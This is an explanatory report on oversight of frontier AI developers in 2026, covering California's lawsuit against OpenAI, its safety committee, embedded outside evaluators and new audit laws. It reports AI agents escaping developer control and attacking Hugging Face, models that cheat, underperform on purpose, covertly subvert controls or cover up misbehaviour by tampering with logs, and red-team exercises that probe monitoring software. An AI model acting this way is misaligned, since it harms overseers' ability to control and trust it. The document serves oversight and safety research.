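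On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company it oversees. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

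No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company had worked thoroughly and openly to understand and correct its models' behaviour, and that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory faces (tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, carrying an AFP report). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed or faced reports of similar break-ins, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's the most serious.

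At the head of the complaint, Bonta cites laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, not the 2025 memorandum. He also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is right, his office had not learned what it needed to know about the incidents from the regular meetings that the memorandum provides for.

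### The criticism of September 2026

Not For Private Gain published its assessment in early September, ten months after the restructuring. It accepted that OpenAI had kept many of its promises, and it counted Kolter's two requests as proof that the committee could delay a model. Its main complaints were about the Foundation board's independence, the committee's resources and the secrecy around the committee's powers.

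**Nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board.** These directors have to oversee decisions they helped make. OpenAI must train them every year in their separate duties, but training cannot make their review independent. By the coalition's count, six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and the two directors who joined in July run banks that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide which directors qualify.

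The Foundation partly answered this complaint on September 9, when it appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He may observe meetings of the company's board but does not vote. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where the Foundation says he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

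Christiano's appointment gave the committee a member who has spent years working on the problem it is supposed to oversee. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

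The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum. The memorandum had required a second director who serves only the Foundation to be appointed within a year, and he joined about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over safety. The timing is weak evidence of how he will vote, but the board's makeup supports the criticism. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards, so Kolter and Christiano need four of those nine to vote with them for a majority. Any other member of the Safety and Security Committee must also come from those nine.

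**The committee had no visible staff.** Its members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, but the ones it announced were for grants and general operations. It still had no chief executive in September. When asked at the Musk trial about staff for safety research, Taylor said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was right that the Foundation doesn't need its own research department. But a committee that reviews the company's safety evidence needs a few people who can check it full-time, and adding Christiano as a director doesn't meet that need, despite his expertise.

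OpenAI could meet some of this need by giving the committee direct access to the outside assessors it now works with. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists four of them. The assessors' findings would be most useful if they reached the committee without passing through management first.

**The limits of the committee's authority were secret.** The coalition asked OpenAI to publish the contract and the 2024 resolution, and to explain whether the committee had reviewed the company's agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's November post places the committee at the top of the company's risk reviews but describes its role only in general terms.

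The coalition also found that OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, was out of date. OpenAI had last revised it in April 2025, so it did not mention the new company or the committee's power to halt a release. In the framework, OpenAI promised to define safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before it reached that level. On September 1 the company declared that Astra had reached that level in cyber operations, but the framework still did not define the safeguards. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework. Until it does, the committee has to judge the most dangerous models by standards the company is still writing.

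### A letter from three former employees

The committee could also get information from staff. In early October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote to the committee and two other groups because those groups "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They warned that colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to avoid model designs that are harder to monitor, and to write clear rules for contact with other organisations.

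OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and it denied retreating from its commitments. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report). Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence, some of which is presumably confidential.

Whoever is right, the dispute matters to the committee because employees who fear for their jobs will be less likely to speak to directors. According to the letter, Balesni had discussed his work on keeping models monitorable with board members and senior executives, so at least some safety staff could reach directors without a formal report. The committee could protect employees who do so by offering its own confidential channel, much like the whistleblowing role that Schuett and colleagues suggest for ethics boards.

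In 2023 OpenAI's staff united against the board, but that may have changed. The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so a committee that halted a model today might have the support of several hundred employees if they knew its reasons.

### The first mission report

The memorandum requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain expected the first report around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI had not published it by early September and may or may not have done so since.

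The coalition wanted the report to cover when and how the committee had used its authority, how it learned of safety incidents, and what money and staff it had. It also asked how OpenAI would keep its charter's promise to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The memorandum calls only for a public report that demonstrates progress. OpenAI could probably satisfy it by describing its products and charitable grants, without telling the public anything new about the committee.

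### What a share sale would change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 that could lead to a stock market listing, as AP (2026) reported. In August its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

A sale would not automatically weaken the Foundation's main power, the right to appoint directors, because that right belongs to the Class N shares however many ordinary shares the company issues. OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to give new investors a vote on directors, and the Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to reduce its own rights.

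The Foundation's ordinary stake would shrink, though, which would weaken the protection against investors who want to remove a director. Not For Private Gain estimates that the stake may already have fallen from 26% to about 22% when OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Investors would then need 86% of the other shares to remove a director, down from 90%. Each new share issue would lower that figure a little further, but it would remain very high.

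The Foundation's wealth is a more awkward problem. Its stake was worth roughly $190 billion on the same estimate, so a halt that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $19 billion on paper. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain warns could bias the committee towards speed. The trustees who elect Anthropic's directors have no such financial interest. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' profits in a safety decision, but a director could argue that money for the Foundation's charitable work serves the mission. The memorandum does not specify whether that argument is allowed.

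A stock market listing would make these conflicts easier to see, because the share price would move within minutes of news of a halt. It would also make it easier for stockholders to sue, as it did at Anthropic. But if they sued over a safety decision, OpenAI's directors would have an unusually good defence, because the company's certificate forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests in such decisions.

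The committee's approval right is less secure than the Class N shares because it rests on a contract between the Foundation and the company, whose boards overlap almost completely. The two could amend the contract, although they would have to send any material change to California promptly. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the contract will survive a share sale. Anthropic disclosed the details of its share classes only when it filed to go public, and OpenAI's prospectus may likewise be the first document to show the public what the committee has the right to approve.

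## Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee get most of their information about a new model from the company that built it. Outside evaluators can test the model themselves, but for years they mostly did so shortly before release, with little time and limited access. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let small teams of evaluators work inside their companies, but on quite different terms.

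### Testing shortly before release

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. It studies whether AI models can complete long tasks without human help, and whether they might cause serious harm in the process. METR's *Featured Research* lists assessments going back to March 2023, when METR tested GPT-4 and Claude.

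In a typical pre-release test, the developer gives evaluators remote access to a nearly finished model. The evaluators set it tasks, compare its results with those of people or older models, and try to make it misbehave. Government testers work similarly. In November 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published their first joint pre-release evaluation, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the institutes compared its biological, cyber and software skills with those of its predecessor and two OpenAI models. They also found it could still give answers it should have withheld.

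Evaluators often had too little time. In April 2025 METR complained that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. It expected more effort to produce better results, so the test may have understated what o3 could do. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, OpenAI said outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. Both accounts can be true, because an evaluator can have several versions of a model and still lack the time to study them.

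A short test also relies on what the company says about the model's training, because the model might, for example, have seen similar tasks before or do badly on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 later that year, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

More time for testing before release would not help with the risks of internal deployment, which is why METR argued in January 2025 that pre-release testing alone was inadequate.

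Outside evaluators gained access faster than they gained the freedom to publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers at least knew that OpenAI could have kept material out of it.

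### Checking the company's own argument

In October 2025 METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report, a document in which the company explains how likely it thinks its models are to cause certain kinds of serious harm, and why. To review such a report, METR has to judge whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion, which takes more than testing the model.

The first report dealt with sabotage, the risk that a model would secretly work against the people using it. Much of the evidence was public. METR (2025) lists capability tests, an audit of the model's behaviour, experiments with deliberately flawed models, and information about safeguards and how released models had behaved. METR also read internal documents, received written answers and interviewed staff.

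For the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR the full text before redaction and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) tried to mark each place in its review where a conclusion relied on evidence the public could not see. It also judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. This is useful because a reviewer who has seen both versions can tell ordinary readers whether a blacked-out paragraph contains a trade secret or an embarrassing weakness, without revealing the contents.

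METR did not always agree with Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's account of the risks from AI that automates AI research, and found that the account did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic did not have to change anything, but the published disagreement is better evidence of METR's independence than favourable reviews are.

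Later that month METR extended this approach to four developers at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. The process had several steps:

1. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning.
2. They answered a questionnaire and supplied non-public evidence about how they controlled their agents.
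3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the conclusions. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* carries METR's own description of this step.
5. METR published a joint report with a statement about redactions. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing that was important to its conclusions.

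The report covered the four weeks from February 16 to March 16, so it could not show what the companies did with their agents for the rest of the year.

Around the same time, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's agents (METR, 2026). METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to do similar work at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. The two exercises found several weaknesses that the companies had not known about. METR also helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face that summer.

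OpenAI set strict terms for this visit. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it, though they could in some earlier projects. OpenAI reported that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

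### Anthropic's three tiers

Dario Amodei promised on September 12 that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators. The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks whom Reuters cites in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On October 14 METR published its own wishes, which included private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day:

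| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can challenge in public |
| 3 | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to tier 2 |

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

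Three kinds of information remained off limits to the evaluators: customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work with other companies. Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal check, if they really matter to a question about risk. METR has also separated the team from the rest of its staff, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work.

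Evaluators are a plausible target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some publicly available models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can only require redactions in narrow categories that it set out in advance. For example, if METR found that a secret training method had made a model more deceptive, Anthropic might remove the description of the method. METR could then object publicly that readers need the description to judge the finding. Readers would then know that METR considered the method a problem and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

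SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in the first tier. In October it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after that review. Anthropic was also working on an agreement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

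Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiner, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

METR has published two reviews since the announcement, one on October 20 about misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on November 5 about the automation of AI research. Both assess sections of Anthropic's August risk report, so the company chose their subjects. METR's list of publications up to November 5 includes no report from the embedded team on risks the team itself chose to investigate.

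Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was also allowed to request an external review of the August report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR and SecureBio reviewed parts of the report anyway, but the trustees could have put their own questions to the reviewers if they had requested a review.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research and METR evaluate AI models. Transluce also examines how models behave and how well companies test them. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI offers each of them some of the resources that its own researchers use, depending on the task:

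| Organisation | Task | Main access | Timing | Conversations with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; monitoring records | Six people for four months | Only with employees OpenAI authorises | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training | The insides of models, studied with Goodfire's own tools | Publishes as the work proceeds | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | General lessons and findings |
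| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during the run; training and monitoring records | One run first; a second assessment under discussion | As the task requires | Report to follow |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Evidence about those tests | A further study planned for 2027 | As the task requires | Report to follow |

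(Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.)

Apollo's assessment is the easiest to judge because Apollo has described its terms in detail. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can limit Apollo to particular models and periods. OpenAI can also withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it is not technically feasible. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

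OpenAI also decides which staff Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest people. To follow up on anything confidential, Apollo has to go through the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

Apollo also cannot publish a claim on an employee's word alone. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo has to find records that prove it or ask OpenAI for a formal confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

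This rule makes some sense, because an engineer can misremember or misunderstand what another team did. However, the problems that staff know about but nobody wrote down are among the best reasons to have an outside evaluator in the building. At Anthropic, METR depends less on a list of authorised employees, because the company encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators.

Redactions work similarly at the two companies. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, even if a conclusion depends on it, and Apollo can explain how much the removal weakens the report. METR has at least one important freedom at OpenAI, which is to set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI chose.

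Goodfire, by contrast, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more so than a critical report would, but it gives the public little independent evidence about the company.

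None of these assessments could have produced much by early December. Even if Apollo had started on the day of the announcement, its four-month period would not end until mid-March 2027.

### Have the chief executives kept their promises?

Anthropic has largely kept Amodei's promise to embed outside evaluators. METR's staff have the access and equipment of employees, and they can publish without permission. Anthropic chose the evaluator itself, but Amodei hadn't promised to let someone else choose. Critics can still point out that the company withholds the architecture of its models and that only one organisation has this much freedom. But Anthropic deserves credit for giving the widest access to an organisation that had publicly criticised one of its risk reports five months earlier.

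Altman made his promise on the same day as Amodei, but accounts of it differ. KJZZ reported that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding access for outside evaluators, which the November agreements do. Mowshowitz says OpenAI committed to match Anthropic's promise, including employee-level access. He welcomes the agreements and calls the four organisations good choices, but finds that OpenAI has fallen short of that commitment. He adds that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

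OpenAI calls this the first phase and plans further embedded assessments. In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, the company presented the agreements as support for a voluntary White House accord that it signed in September. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise, and he suspects that OpenAI is backing away from that promise. Apollo is more hopeful. According to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad*, Apollo believes that truly independent scrutiny requires the access an employee has, and it calls the project an "ambitious first step" in that direction.

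Mowshowitz has the better argument about the present, because Apollo needs OpenAI's permission to question each employee, while a member of OpenAI's own safety team does not. Altman's commitment does not seem to have come with a deadline, so OpenAI could still keep it in a later phase.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in early October made the rules on talking to evaluators much more sensitive. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

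Balesni gave a similar account. He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak believes the actual reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang warned that anyone at OpenAI who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, but did not describe a conversation about evaluators.

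OpenAI accuses the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company told the Wall Street Journal the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI has not explained publicly what else they did.

A company can reasonably dismiss someone who sends secrets to an outsider without permission, even if the outsider is a safety evaluator. But if Korbak's account is accurate, the company should have been able to tell him in writing which rule he broke. Unless the company identifies the rule, other employees cannot tell which conversations with METR are safe.

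The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR less than six weeks after they published their letter. The dismissals' effect on the staff whom evaluators want to interview is harder to observe. Apollo's system of authorised employees may help, because engineers on the list know that they are allowed to speak. But it leaves out anyone OpenAI would rather not have interviewed, which could include people with the most serious complaints.

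### Who pays the evaluators?

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and no money from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations from funders such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. It also receives some money from the UK government's AI Security Institute and has a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

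METR has tightened its funding rules. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier developers.

It does use a large amount of free access to the companies' models. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, does too. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts model credits from six companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage said AVERI was not paid for its audit of DeepMind.

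Free access to a model creates a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, because an evaluator can't pay salaries with model credits and could hardly test a model without using it. But large-scale testing is expensive, so an evaluator that lost its credits would have to find the money elsewhere or run fewer tests.

I would worry more about the invitation than the credits.

The companies decide whom to admit, and even a well-funded evaluator loses the evidence its work depends on if it loses access. Reuters quotes unnamed experts who share this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI. METR offers some reassurance, since it criticised Anthropic's report in May and received the company's widest access in October. But this is only one case, and evaluators with less money or a smaller reputation may be more careful about criticising companies.

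Donations also may not be enough. METR and AVERI can afford to review a handful of companies for free, but regular audits of the whole industry would cost much more. Brundage has suggested that developers could pay into a common fund, so that no auditor would depend on money from the company it reviews.

### Can six people keep up?

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of experience. Evaluators with employee-level access also receive as much material as an employee, and Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with it. He would like Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models become more capable.

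The Hugging Face incident involved more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, six people working 40 hours a week would need nearly five weeks to read them all. Those messages came from one group of agents in one set of tests, and a developer may run thousands of agents every day.

Evaluators do not have to read everything, however. Apollo has four claims to examine and METR has one training run at OpenAI, and both can concentrate on the records most likely to prove the company wrong. One or two people spent three weeks on each of the monitoring exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI and still found problems that the companies had missed. A small team can therefore show that a safeguard is faulty, but showing that nothing else is wrong is much harder.

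Evaluators already use AI models to read some of the evidence. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also revealed many cases of cheating. It is unclear what share of the evidence models read today and how much of that a person checks afterwards. The share read by models has probably grown, because the records have become far longer while the teams have stayed small.

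Using AI in this way has risks. A reviewing model may have the same blind spots as the model under review, especially if the same company made both. Agents may also tamper with the evidence. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems had started to cover up their misbehaviour, and that developers should protect their logging tools as carefully as their most important security systems. A human evaluator who reads only an AI's summary could also trust it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

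Evaluators can measure some of this risk by checking what the AI lets through. Suppose a model reads 70,000 messages, flags 1,000 as suspicious and clears the other 69,000. People then read all the flagged messages and a random 1,000 of the cleared ones. If they find no misbehaviour in the random sample, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the cleared messages contain any. But that could still be about 200 messages, and any one of them could contain the plan for an attack. Evaluators could reduce this uncertainty by reading a larger sample, or by planting known examples of misbehaviour to see how many the model catches. If they published the results of these checks, readers could judge how far to trust a review that relied partly on AI.

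## Reviews required by law or industry agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to invite outside evaluators, but a developer with a legal duty to be reviewed cannot decline. Illinois will impose such a duty in 2028, and other lawmakers have written or proposed their own rules on outside review. Most of these rules still let the developer choose its reviewer, and the developer normally pays for the review.

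| | Who is reviewed | Who chooses the reviewer | What the public sees | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The developer, within rules on competence and conflicts of interest | Audit results | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | The developer | A summary, where it would help to assess or reduce the risk | Fines; in serious cases, restriction or recall of the model |
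| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | Frontier developers above certain levels of revenue and spending | The developer; the largest must use a licensed verifier | A redacted audit report | Daily fines; in an emergency, suspension of the model |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | The six companies that signed it | The company | Nothing specified | The company's own board sees to a remedy |

### What an Illinois auditor will check

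Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

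Such a developer must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of its models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Each year an independent auditor must check whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act and assess its internal controls for compliance. The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first reaches the threshold, whichever is later.

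A compliance audit is narrower than an audit of whether the models are safe. If a framework promises that staff will test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, an auditor can check whether they ran the tests, recorded the results and obtained the right approvals. The developer could pass even if the tests were too easy. But the audit can still catch some important failures. For example, it could have documented that OpenAI declared Astra's cyber capabilities critical before defining the safeguards its framework promised for that level.

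The Illinois law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Such rules can exclude an auditor who owns stock in the developer, but it is much harder to write a rule that prevents an auditor from being influenced by the hope of being rehired.

A bad report does not stop a release. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest developer subject to the audits, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. Companies may worry more about publication than the fine, since customers and investors will be able to read about the failure.

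The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns and to give officers and directors a summary of the reports every quarter. The channel could matter as much as the audit, because engineers see things every week that an annual auditor will miss.

### California certifies the reviewers

Two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026 are meant to ensure that competent auditors are available to companies that want one or must hire one under another law. Neither law requires frontier developers to undergo an annual audit.

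California's SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency will recognise "independent verification organizations" that have the expertise to assess AI systems. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill said these bodies could either check whether a model complies with state law or assess it against an "advanced safety standard". The public would learn more from a favourable result on the second, provided the standard was demanding.

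The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A registry makes it easier to identify auditors and see whether they meet those standards. It would also let the state exclude auditors who do poor work, but only if someone checks the work.

Confidentiality rules could limit what an auditor does with a bad finding. A 2025 version of AB 1405, which the California Legislature analysed, allowed auditors to disclose a client's information in response to a subpoena or a government regulator's official inquiry, among other exceptions to confidentiality. An auditor bound by such a rule may not be free to report a problem before a regulator asks. The final law may differ on this point.

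Under a voluntary scheme, the developers that most need a review are the least likely to ask for one. But a developer that must hire an auditor in Illinois could look for one on California's list, and a future law that made reviews compulsory could draw on the reviewers already listed there.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House on July 23, 2026. It would go further than Illinois by having someone outside an AI company judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, and by allowing the government to stop a model.

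The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill as introduced. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need an annual compliance audit, much as in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would work continuously and could see unredacted records at any time.

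Verifiers would have to decide whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include incidents in which the model helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack itself or escapes its developer's control.

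That comparison would be extremely hard to make. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a small and disputed chance of an epidemic. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results, and a developer would prefer to hire the more optimistic one.

In an emergency the process would run as follows:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.
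2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model. Unless the danger is too urgent, the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.

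An order could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. That would address the gap exposed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million over the life of a provisional order.

Under the bill as introduced, the emergency power could be used to suspend a model only if danger were imminent. A verifier who found serious weaknesses that posed no imminent danger could report them, and the developer might face fines. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification, supports the bill because verifiers would compete to improve their methods and the government could revoke the licences of unreliable ones. But Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

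OpenAI has endorsed required third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The dispute in Congress has mostly been about state regulation. Section 9 of the original bill would have barred states from imposing new auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting duties on developers, and Trahan's office named the Illinois law as one of the section's targets. If Congress had passed that version quickly, the first Illinois audit might never have taken place.

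In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the bill could reach the House floor in December as part of a package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By late November, the elections had given the Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, and Trahan was rewriting the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she released an outline on November 19 under which more protective state laws would remain in force. She had not released the full text by November 29.

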